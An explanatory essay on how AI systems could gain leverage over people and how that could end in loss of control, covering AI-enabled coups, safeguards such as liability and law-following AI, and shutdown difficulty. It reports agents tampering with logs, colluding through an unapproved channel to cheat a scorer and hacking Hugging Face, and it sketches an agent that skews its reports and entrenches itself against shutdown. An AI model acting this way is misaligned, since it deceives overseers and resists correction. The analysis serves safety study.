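Like Fisher, the three worry that automation would remove the people who can refuse a ruler's orders. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. The coup collapsed within three days. Military robots that obeyed one man would have stormed the building. Software could likewise replace officials who might resign or talk to the press, and a strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

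Forethought identifies three things that would make such a coup easier. A leader could openly insist that government or military AI put his orders first, perhaps with only minimal checks that they were legal. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him, and they would then pass that loyalty on to the systems they helped build, including some that an army later bought. A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack. All three depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of 2025, and Forethought expects pressure to make such systems obey the law.

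In this scenario, people gain power by using the AI as a tool, and it may do exactly what they ask. Robots that storm a building are also direct force, so the new ruler doesn't take power through AI leverage. Dependence matters because the ruler used to need soldiers and officials, which gave them leverage over him. AI would remove that need, and their leverage with it.

A ruler who replaced his generals with AI would depend on the AI instead. That might be more dangerous for him, because generals can at least disagree with one another. Forethought warns that if the AI were secretly misaligned, his coup might last only until the AI took power for itself.

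### How dependent are people already?

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Leases, some running for 30 years, made up $1.3 trillion of this. Alphabet alone had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. The total covers energy, equipment and buildings, but also some spending that has little to do with AI, such as content licences. These commitments are in addition to the more than $1 trillion that big technology companies had already spent on AI infrastructure by July, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026).

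This money is better evidence that the companies depend on AI than that their customers do, since the customers could still stop using it tomorrow. But a company that owes 30 years of rent on a data centre has a strong reason to oppose anything that would leave the building empty. That makes it harder for a society to give up AI in general, but not one suspect system, because the same data centre could run a different model.

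AI laboratories may depend on AI more than anyone else does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code in September 2026. This is one company's figure, and it measures output rather than dependence. If Anthropic's engineers had to stop using Claude, those who could still write the code themselves would only work more slowly, but those who no longer understood it would be in the same position as the hospital without schedulers. They would also have to investigate a suspect model with tools that the model had largely written.

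In November 2026, a public quarrel broke out over how much to hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing its decisions would lead to deaths. Mills also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." But he had said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

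Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Both men work for competitors of Anthropic, and those companies stand to gain if Anthropic looks sinister. Their companies are also building systems that take over people's work.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes his post as separating the question of whether machines should govern people, which he opposes, from the question of whether they should do more of people's work and make more of the decisions it involves.

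That distinction is sensible, but dependence tends to blur it. The hospital network handed over control of its beds, then its drugs, then its operating schedule, each time for good reasons. It ended up with a system it could hardly switch off, without ever deciding that an AI should govern it. Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Even if he is right, the hospital would be wise to keep a few people who can still allocate beds by hand, in case it has misjudged the AI.

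## What stands in the way of an AI using these channels?

A hospital that keeps a few human schedulers is guarding against one channel. Some obstacles are broader and would hinder an AI even if nobody planned for them. Institutions are slow, people resent manipulation, and other AIs have different goals. Lawmakers and AI companies are also trying to add safeguards.

### Capability is not power

Chess programs have been better than every human champion for about twenty years without gaining any power over them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a general argument along these lines. They distinguish what a system can do from its power to change its surroundings, and they think people can keep a system's abilities from turning into that power.

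The "normal" technologies to which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI include electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, and then businesses have to buy it and reorganise their work around it. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025, but with people and organisations still in charge of it, and with people spending more and more of their working time controlling it.

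Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Gaining leverage is also mostly open-ended work, since an AI has no automatic score for whether a landlord trusts it.

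Relying on human bottlenecks is risky because an AI could use these channels on the people involved. If a drug can't go on sale until an inspector signs a form, an AI trying to get it on sale has a reason to pay, persuade or threaten the inspector. If many people have the job of controlling AI, an AI could gain a lot by influencing any of them. Gaining leverage also requires much less reorganisation than adopting electricity did. For example, an AI can help someone file a lawsuit without any change to the courthouse.

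Adoption has also been fast in some places. Anthropic handed over most of its code-writing to AI within a few years, and a misaligned system could do a lot of harm inside an AI company.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. That prediction is still mostly untested. AI has since out-argued champion debaters and raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but the donors gave up only pennies. Narayanan and Kapoor had also already objected to using donations as evidence, because people often give to charity anyway.

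*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right. The essay's objection is strong against stories in which an AI goes from clever to all-powerful in a week, but much weaker against an AI that slowly gains money, allies and responsibilities, because such an AI can move at the speed of the institutions around it.

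### What happens when people notice?

An AI without gunmen would be far easier to defy than the Mafia, but its victims would still have to find one another. Sicilian shopkeepers who paid the Mafia protection money generally knew who was extorting them. In 1991 the Mafia murdered Libero Grassi, a Palermo clothing manufacturer who had publicly refused to pay and found few others willing to join him. In 2004 some young people covered the city with stickers condemning the payments, and more than a thousand businesses have since joined the movement they started.

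People have already begun to organise over AI. After Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and repair any harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would set up a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of one of them, the SAFE AI Act, complained that models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

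However, break-ins and false police reports are conspicuous, and even so the police didn't know about the murder tip until Anthropic told them. People have nothing to report if an AI pays them properly for ordinary work, or answers their questions so well that they stop asking anyone else. If somebody did warn others about the AI, its satisfied users might defend it, as GPT-4o's users did.

Public anger is a good defence against threats and smears, because they create victims with a grievance, but a poor one against payment and dependence. Laws that respond to public anger also take time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would start 18 months after the bill passed.

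### Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

Several companies build highly capable AI, so people whom one system is trying to manipulate could use another to protect themselves. A defendant's AI can answer a lawsuit about as cheaply as the plaintiff's AI wrote it, and a second chatbot can check the first one's answers. A hospital that buys AI from two suppliers can drop one. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they want governments and companies to put much more effort into it.

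Rivals help less with exposure. Once a secret is out, no AI can make people forget it.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would balance one another in a way that protected people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their book's online supplement, they suggest that one AI might get so far ahead that it has no rivals. They also suggest that several AIs might merge, or build a single successor to pursue all their goals, to avoid the losses from competing. They say it is hard to predict how many AIs would end up mattering.

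They also think AIs could make deals with one another that people couldn't join. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds to check that neither plans to cheat, or jointly design a third AI that both trust. A person invited into such a deal couldn't tell whether the design was honest.

Current systems can't strike bargains like these, but they do cooperate in cruder ways. Claude agreed with competing agents to fix prices in Andon Labs' simulated market, and about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated for days to trick a scorer. Mind-reading is much more speculative. If anyone invented a reliable way to check whether an AI is honest, people would want to use it too, and it could solve a good part of the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that people would need an AI's help to understand the results, and would then have to trust that AI.

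Even AIs that never merged might keep the peace among themselves in ways that harm people. In 1772, the rival powers Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance between them by each taking a piece of Poland. All three gained, and none had any reason to object on Poland's behalf. Competition between AIs protects people only if some of the competitors are working for people, so it can't replace alignment. It would still make it much harder for one badly misaligned system among several good ones to gain leverage.

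### Could trade keep the peace?

Most exchange does no harm. A person who restocks shelves for an AI at a fair wage is better off, and so are the shop's customers. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further, arguing in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AIs the right to trade would make a catastrophic conflict less likely.

One argument starts with an AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, can carry out long plans, and has goals that differ at least somewhat from ours. Under current law, the company that built the AI owns it. The company has a strong incentive to switch it off or retrain it, because an AI whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent is much less valuable than a replacement with 80 per cent overlap. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist. Its resistance gives the company, and eventually the government, even more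 reason to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with people's listed first in each pair and the AI's second.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
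| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same payoffs. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 if both had held back.

Two obvious remedies fail, in their view. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects to be switched off. Promising not to switch it off fails because people can't guarantee that they'll keep the promise as AI gets more powerful, and because a right not to be switched off helps the AI only by taking something away from people.

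One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies already can. An AI and a company couldn't rely on a contract never to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach would no longer exist to sue. But they could make small bargains that a court can enforce, such as trading computing time for a new medicine. Each bargain would leave both sides slightly better off, and billions of them would add up to far more than either side could gain from a fight.

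To add this to the table, let *T* be the value to each side of future trade, which happens only if both hold back. Peace is now worth 3 + *T* to each side. If *T* is more than 1, a side whose opponent holds back does better by holding back too.

Attacking is still the best answer to an attack, however, so each side has to think about what the other will do. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back earns *p*(3 + *T*) on average, and attacking earns 4*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when

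*p* > 1/*T*.

If *T* is 2, each side has to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other will hold back, but if *T* is 10, anything above 10 per cent is enough. Trade therefore doesn't guarantee peace, but peace requires less trust when trade is more valuable.

A lot depends on whether people would have anything to sell to an AI. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the idea that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and could do somebody's bookkeeping in ten minutes. It would lose about $167 by stopping to do the books, so it does better to pay a person $50 to do them. But if it can run another copy of itself for those ten minutes at a cost of $2, it won't pay the $50, so the argument holds only if computing power stays scarce.

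Comparative advantage also implies only that *T* is above zero, but in the table it has to be above 1, because the AI compares what it can earn from people with what it could take from them. People own land and power stations, which might be worth more to an AI than anything people could do for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares object more broadly that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. We don't expect a farmer to steal from his neighbours just because he takes eggs from his hens. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board of options. We would struggle to say when or how the humans there would take over, but we could easily predict that the mice would end up with very little power.

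These two positions are mostly about different AIs. People might have plenty to offer a system of roughly human ability, which still needs someone to fix its power supply, but almost nothing to offer one that sees them as people see mice. So the proposal would be most useful during the period when leverage matters most to an AI. But an AI could trade peacefully during that period while preparing for the one after. Salib and Goldstein distrust people's promises because nobody can guarantee them as AI gets stronger, and that reason applies at least as well to an AI's good behaviour.

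The proposal would also widen two of the channels. An AI with these rights could hire people, hold money without a human owner, and sue in its own name. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AIs would use their rights to gain power, and conclude that wherever the rights made a difference, the expected effect would be good. A fine might deter an AI from fraud if it had property to lose. That is a fair answer about illegal conduct, but it doesn't cover an AI that gets rich legally and buys up what people can't do without. The question is theoretical for now, and the American states that have passed laws on AI personhood have ruled out granting it.

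### Who is behind the account?

Some safeguards already make it harder for an AI to act anonymously. Banks must verify their customers' identities. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. Since 2019, California has banned people from concealing that they are using a bot in order to deceive someone into buying something or voting a certain way.

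No general rule yet connects every AI agent to a person who must answer for it. Arbel and colleagues have proposed creating such a link through AI-run companies with human owners, and other researchers have suggested giving each agent an identifier, like a car's number plate. In the MJ Rathbun case, the agent published its attack under a name of its own, and ten months later nobody has publicly identified the person who ran it.

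Identification would help most against payment and legal threats. A worker could find out who was really hiring, and a judge could see that one system was behind hundreds of complaints. It would help less against persuasion, since people in the experiments knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds. It wouldn't reduce dependence, because the hospital already knows who supplies its software. An AI could also evade it by paying someone a few hundred dollars a month to put their name to anything, unless that person faced serious penalties for what the AI did.

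### Making developers pay

Developers would have a stronger reason to prevent harmful leverage if they had to compensate its victims. The Trump administration prefers this kind of liability over new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if AI's creators are "liable for what they build and generate".

American law might not hold anyone liable for what an AI agent does. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. It is also unclear who should pay when one company builds a model and another deploys it. Stanciuc quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warned that an agent might do something criminal by human standards "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

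Accident victims normally have to show that somebody was careless, which in a case involving AI would mean examining how the developer trained and tested its model. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would also make it easier for third parties to sue them. A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers developers who fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

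A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, also covers AI models that anyone can download. It would make their developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, even if somebody else had modified the model. It would also cancel contracts that make customers cover a developer's losses, so a large company couldn't shift those losses to a small one.

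Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Scott Shambaugh, who had no connection with the agent that attacked him, seems to be the sort of person this would protect. But nobody has identified the model behind the agent, so he wouldn't know which developer to sue. The developer might also argue that the operator's instructions caused the attack.

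All of these are proposals. The European Commission withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants a new attempt, discuss the gaps this left. A revised EU law on defective products does cover software, and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a ruined reputation or money paid to a blackmailer.

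Liability also requires a victim who is willing to sue. Someone whose secret an AI is threatening to reveal may not want to describe it in court. Someone an AI has persuaded may not feel like a victim, and a firm that depends on an AI may have no loss to claim.

Very large harms create another difficulty, because a developer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 billion of damage, and could remove the risk for $50 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the precaution is well worth the money. But the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million, so it saves money by skipping the precaution. Compulsory insurance could help, if any insurer would sell it. Otherwise, somebody has to stop the harm in advance, and the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to do so almost immediately.

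### An AI that obeys the law

In their 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders. They fear that a perfectly obedient agent would be an "AI henchman", willing to commit any crime for its owner. Their proposal focuses on high-stakes uses such as government, and on the core parts of criminal and constitutional law, since no person or machine could obey every law exactly. Developers wouldn't have to write these laws as computer code, because language models can already read them.

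One proposal is to place legal duties on the AI itself. Salib and Goldstein object that duties are useless if an AI has nothing to lose, but a law-following AI would comply because its developers had trained it to, even if it didn't fear punishment. The proposal therefore depends on the training working, which is hard to check because an AI that obeys the law only while it thinks someone is watching would pass the same tests as one that always obeys it.

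If the training did work, it would rule out many of the schemes in earlier sections. The AI couldn't blackmail an executive, bribe an official or steal cryptocurrency, and in New York it couldn't coerce someone by threatening to report their crime.

An AI with bad aims could gain a great deal of leverage even if it obeyed the law, much as ruthless businesspeople with excellent lawyers often get their way. Paying and persuading people are both legal. A company can lawfully become the only supplier that a hospital can use. An AI could threaten to sue over a real but trivial breach of contract, knowing that the defence would cost more than giving in. GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker was probably legal too.

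Standards stricter than the law's could close part of this gap. The American Bar Association's model rules, for example, forbid lawyers to use methods that have no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay or burden someone. A developer could train an AI to follow a similar rule even when it isn't working as a lawyer. That would stop threats meant purely to wear people down, but only if the AI judged its own purpose honestly. Companies already train models to refuse many illegal requests, but no law requires AI agents in general to be law-following in O'Keefe's sense.

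### Company rules on manipulation

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. Both publish frameworks that identify dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do if a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm.

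OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. The company dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would handle the problem in other ways, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its products in political campaigns and lobbying.

The EU's code of practice for the most capable models lists harmful manipulation among four risks that companies must assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the code is voluntary and that OpenAI has signed it. By signing, OpenAI committed to assessing a risk that it removed from its own framework. The AI Act itself is binding, and since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort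 people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

These rules mostly address large-scale manipulation. An AI that persuades one technician to plug in a cable would fall far below Google DeepMind's threshold unless the consequences were severe. The EU code comes closer to covering manipulation of individuals, because it mentions attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations.

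Companies might also clear a model that is unusually good at getting people to act if they test only for changes of opinion. In the petition experiments, how much an AI changed people's opinions was almost unrelated to how many of them signed. A better test would measure what people do when acting requires some sacrifice, as far as an ethics committee allowed it.

### Keeping a way out

Few of these safeguards address dependence. Identifying the AI doesn't make it easier to replace, and an AI can become indispensable without breaking a law, harming anyone or saying anything manipulative.

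Some rules written for other reasons help limit the leverage an AI could gain. Since January 2025, the EU has required banks and insurers to have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical part of their business. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency require AI developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power, combined with a related power to limit the growth of capabilities, would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research, where dependence on AI may be growing fastest.

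But a written exit plan is of little use if the people it relies on have left. A regulator could test such a plan by making a bank run one department without its AI for a day and checking how much of the work got done.

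## How could leverage over people lead to loss of control?

Leverage over people leads to loss of control when it keeps them from correcting, restraining or shutting down an AI that they would otherwise stop. For example, a bank can switch off a department's AI if it has practised running the department without it. Without that practice, the bank may be unable to stop the AI, even if it owns the system and has every legal right to do so.

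### What counts as losing control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "loss of control" only for severe cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. To cause this, an AI would need the ability, the disposition and the opportunity. Among the abilities the report lists, persuading people and working out what they believe and want matter especially for leverage.

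People can also initiate efforts to undermine control of an AI. Someone could instruct a system to undermine its own controls, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that people who grow attached to AI systems may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. An AI with devoted users might therefore gain freedoms without trying to.

Chin and colleagues start from what people want to do. Their example is a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he can't cook. On their account, staying in control requires a working loop in which people sense what is happening, decide what to do, and intervene. People also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. For example, fake evidence made with AI could overwhelm a court, and the judges would lose some control even though no AI had gained any.

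The narrower definition is more useful for deciding when to be alarmed. Under the broader one, as Chin and colleagues accept, people have long been at risk of losing control, so a new case may be fairly minor. But the broader definition is better for working out how a severe loss might begin, because leverage can break the loop at any point, even while the AI stays where its owners put it.

### Switching off a wholesaler's AI

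*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that switching off an AI is often a practical and effective safeguard. Shutdown becomes harder when the AI supports essential services, when several organisations are involved, or when people have already acted on its output. It then depends on people as well as technology, because people must notice a problem, agree that it is serious, have the authority to act, carry out the decision and keep it in force.

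Imagine a food wholesaler that supplies 300 village shops and lets an AI agent handle its orders, delivery routes and contracts. The owners want full shelves at low cost. The agent's training gave it a slightly different aim, to keep every van on the road all day, so it sends out two half-empty vans where one full one would do. This wastes £40,000 a month. The agent also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because the vans would then stand idle. It never lies, breaks a law or physically harms anyone.

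The problem is hard to notice because people depend on the agent for the figures that would reveal it. Its monthly report opens with the cost per delivery, which has fallen because the trips are shorter, and gives the total cost on page nine. A year passes before an accounts clerk compares the fuel bill with an old one and reports the difference to the operations director.

Persuasion and payment both make it hard to get people to agree that the waste is serious. When the director asks the agent for an explanation, it gives her 40 accurate reasons within seconds, including fresher bread and fewer empty shelves. In the experiments on political opinion, chatbots were persuasive because they gave long lists of reasons. The director then asks other people. The drivers like the extra paid hours and the shopkeepers like daily deliveries. Nearly everyone she talks to is better off with things as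 they are, so the clerk starts to seem unreasonable.

The director eventually agrees with the clerk, but by then she lacks the authority to act alone. Over two years she has signed contracts, negotiated by the agent, that promise the shops daily deliveries and compensation for every missed day. Only the board can decide to break so many contracts. The agent correctly advises the board that the shops could sue, and the board may worry more about the cost of defending those claims than about the chance of losing. Nobody threatens the director, but she knows an inquiry would show that she signed most of the contracts without reading them, so she proposes a review instead of a shutdown.

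Suppose the board votes to shut the agent down anyway. A technician can stop the program in a minute, but the two people who used to plan the routes have retired, the shops' tills send their orders straight to the agent, and three haulage firms arrange their shifts around its schedule. The board therefore sets the shutdown for six months later, and the agent keeps working until then.

Keeping the agent off may be the hardest part. By the third day without it, 60 shops have no milk and their owners are calling board members at home. The board turns the agent back on for dairy orders only, and a week later for everything else. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and, under pressure from customers, promised about a day later to bring it back, though losing a chatbot is usually less serious than a shop losing its milk supply.

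For Chin and colleagues, whether the wholesaler has lost control of its AI depends on whose control is in question, and over what. The owners have lost control of their delivery costs, since they set an attainable goal and can't reach it, but they can still sell the company. Bengio and colleagues would probably say the wholesaler hasn't lost control, because a determined board could put up with a few bad months and hire route planners from a competitor. That would change if agents like this one ran every wholesaler in the country, because there would be no planners to hire and a few bad months could mean a national food shortage.

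None of the five steps was close to impossible, but small obstacles add up. If people have a 90 per cent chance of getting through each step, they complete all five about 59 per cent of the time. If leverage lowers the chance at each step to 70 per cent, they succeed only about 17 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented, and in practice the steps affect one another.)

People can also try again after a failed attempt. A board that tries every three months, with a 17 per cent chance of success each time, has about a 77 per cent chance of succeeding within two years. But if the firm becomes so much more dependent after each failure that the next attempt is half as likely to work, the board's chance of ever succeeding is about 30 per cent.

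### When can people take leverage back?

People can still end an AI's influence over them if they can bear the consequences of no longer cooperating with it, and if those consequences don't keep getting worse while they hesitate. The AI's leverage becomes irreversible when people have no realistic way to end it.

The channels differ in how long their leverage lasts. Somebody who works for an AI can resign, and a contract eventually runs out. Persuasion fades, as it did in the debating experiments, where most of the AI's effect had gone after about ten months. A threat of exposure stops working once the secret is out. Dependence is the most likely to grow if nobody acts, because people lose skills they don't use and those who still have them retire.

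Claims that a loss of control would be permanent need strong evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failing to recover by some date doesn't show that recovery is impossible. A wholesaler that still relies on its AI agent after five years may never have seriously tried to replace it. Showing that the loss is permanent would require explaining why every realistic way of regaining control will remain unavailable.

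The paper also distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. A country might let software run most of its tax office but keep 500 trained officials in reserve. People there would have little influence over daily decisions but a good chance of regaining it. In another country, ministers might still sign every decision, but if nobody there could make one without the software, their authority would be mostly formal.

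### Why would every safeguard fail?

For an AI to take control permanently, many things have to go wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists the failures in order: developers fail to align the system, tests fail to reveal this, containment and governance fail, people fail to intervene in time, and then they fail to recover. According to the paper, each failure needs its own explanation, because evidence for one isn't evidence for the rest.

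Arguments about leverage should explain why everyone who could have stopped the AI failed to, because it is easy to jump from an AI that blackmails an executive to an AI that runs the world. The blackmail might explain why the executive didn't intervene, but not why his colleagues, the police and the company's competitors all failed as well.

However, safeguards that look separate can share a weakness. The wholesaler has an accountant, an auditor and a board, but all three work from figures that the agent supplies. Many other safeguards share a similar weakness because they depend on people, who run the tests, read the monitoring reports, write the regulations and order the shutdowns. An AI with leverage over the right people could therefore weaken several safeguards at once.

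The paper also divides the overall risk into two parts. Let *E* be a permanent loss, such as human extinction or disempowerment, and let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI. If *Q* is the chance that people avoid permanent loss after such a catastrophe, then

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*).

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe, a 90 per cent chance of avoiding permanent loss if one happens, and a 1 per cent chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe. The catastrophe route contributes 0.2 percentage points and the quiet route, without a catastrophe, contributes 1, for a total of 1.2 per cent. Anyone who watched only for catastrophes would miss five-sixths of the risk. These numbers are also invented, and the paper gives no estimates, so the formula can't show which route is more likely. It does show that leverage could matter even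 if it never caused a disaster. For example, a country full of wholesalers that can't switch off their agents would be on the quiet route.

### The sudden route and the gradual one

On the sudden route, a misaligned AI builds up leverage covertly and uses it when somebody tries to stop it. The wholesaler's agent might seek long contracts because they make it harder to remove. It would say nothing until the board scheduled a vote, then remind the shops of their right to compensation, the drivers of their extra hours and the director of what she had signed.

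On the gradual route, the firm ends up with the same contracts because they are good business, without anyone trying to entrench anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this route for whole societies.

An investigator couldn't tell from the contracts whether the firm's dependence on the agent built up by accident or because the agent was protecting itself. The difference would show when the firm tried to reduce that dependence, for example by hiring two route planners. If the dependence was accidental, the agent will add them to the payroll. If the agent has been protecting itself, it may write a long memo on why the firm can't afford them, or steer them to a job at another firm. A company could therefore test its AI by starting to reduce its dependence and watching the response. A very capable AI might recognise the test and wait for it to finish, but the company would still have hired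 the planners.

An AI on the sudden route has to keep a secret for a long time, perhaps years, and one discovery could unite people against it. On the gradual route, there is no secret to discover and no single day when things go wrong, so people may never feel a need to act. But they have more time to fix problems, and the system isn't trying to stop them.

Bengio and colleagues discuss active loss of control in one section and over-reliance on AI partly in another. Separating them makes sense for research because the remedies differ. Inspecting an AI for hidden aims doesn't help a firm whose staff no longer know how to plan a route. But the two problems could easily combine. If a society had already become dependent on AI by accident, a misaligned system would need to build much less leverage in secret.

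### How powerful would the AI have to be?

Bales distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. In *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. In *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to make a good life, for example because they can't get food or shelter. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its say in where civilisation goes.

Leverage over people best fits the sense of loss of control as domination. The wholesaler's agent arguably has a little illegitimate power over the board, but the villagers still live as they like and have fresher bread, and humanity has as much influence over its future as before.

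Incapacitation and disenfranchisement are much more likely if an AI's goals cover large parts of the world and stretch far into the future. An agent that wants to keep 40 vans busy has no use for parliament. Bales lists ten claims that bear on whether AI would radically disempower people. Four concern what AI systems want:

- some systems pursue goals;
- some of those goals are very broad;
- people fail to make the goals compatible with human flourishing;
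- the goals reward seeking power.

Three of the conditions concern the AI systems' position. Some of these systems are far more capable than people at a range of relevant tasks, they outnumber people, and people voluntarily give them a lot of power. The remaining three conditions concern the wider situation. AI systems must pass through a stage where they can gain power over people and still have something to gain or fear from them. Force must serve them better than peaceful cooperation, and they must gain power in ways that leave people with less power.

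Bales doesn't think all ten claims must be true for radical disempowerment to happen, or that it would be certain if they were. But he concludes that its most radical forms require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he finds the existing arguments for such empowerment speculative. He thinks the case for disempowerment is fairly strong if Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right about how capable and ambitious AI will be, but he leaves open whether they are.

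An AI that relies on wages and persuasion rather than force has to keep people willing, and often leaves them better off. Leverage alone therefore gives more reason to expect mild disempowerment than radical disempowerment. But it could disempower people more than the example of a fair wage suggests. Bales notes that critics accuse the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and China's Belt and Road programme of foreign investment of using economic ties to gain power over weaker countries.

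He also sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together disempower people even if none of them tried to. To extend the wholesaler example, if 10,000 agents each kept their own vans busy, people could lose most of their say over how goods move around the country. No single agent would need to be extremely powerful, although together they would have to control a great deal.

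### Where do current systems stand?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened.

The agents belonged to the group of about 1,200 that coordinated for days to trick a scorer. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated through an unapproved message board. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt, they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They also tried to tamper with logs so that the scorer would accept the cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

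Tampering with logs interferes with the first step of shutdown, because people can't respond to what they don't notice. The agents also kept a joint effort going for days, a kind of persistence that Bengio and colleagues had found lacking in February. But they worked on computers rather than people, and didn't have to win anyone's trust or wait for anyone to sign a contract. The incident is therefore much better evidence that they can coordinate than that they can gain leverage. At least one agent also judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, so an AI can't always count on other AIs to cooperate.

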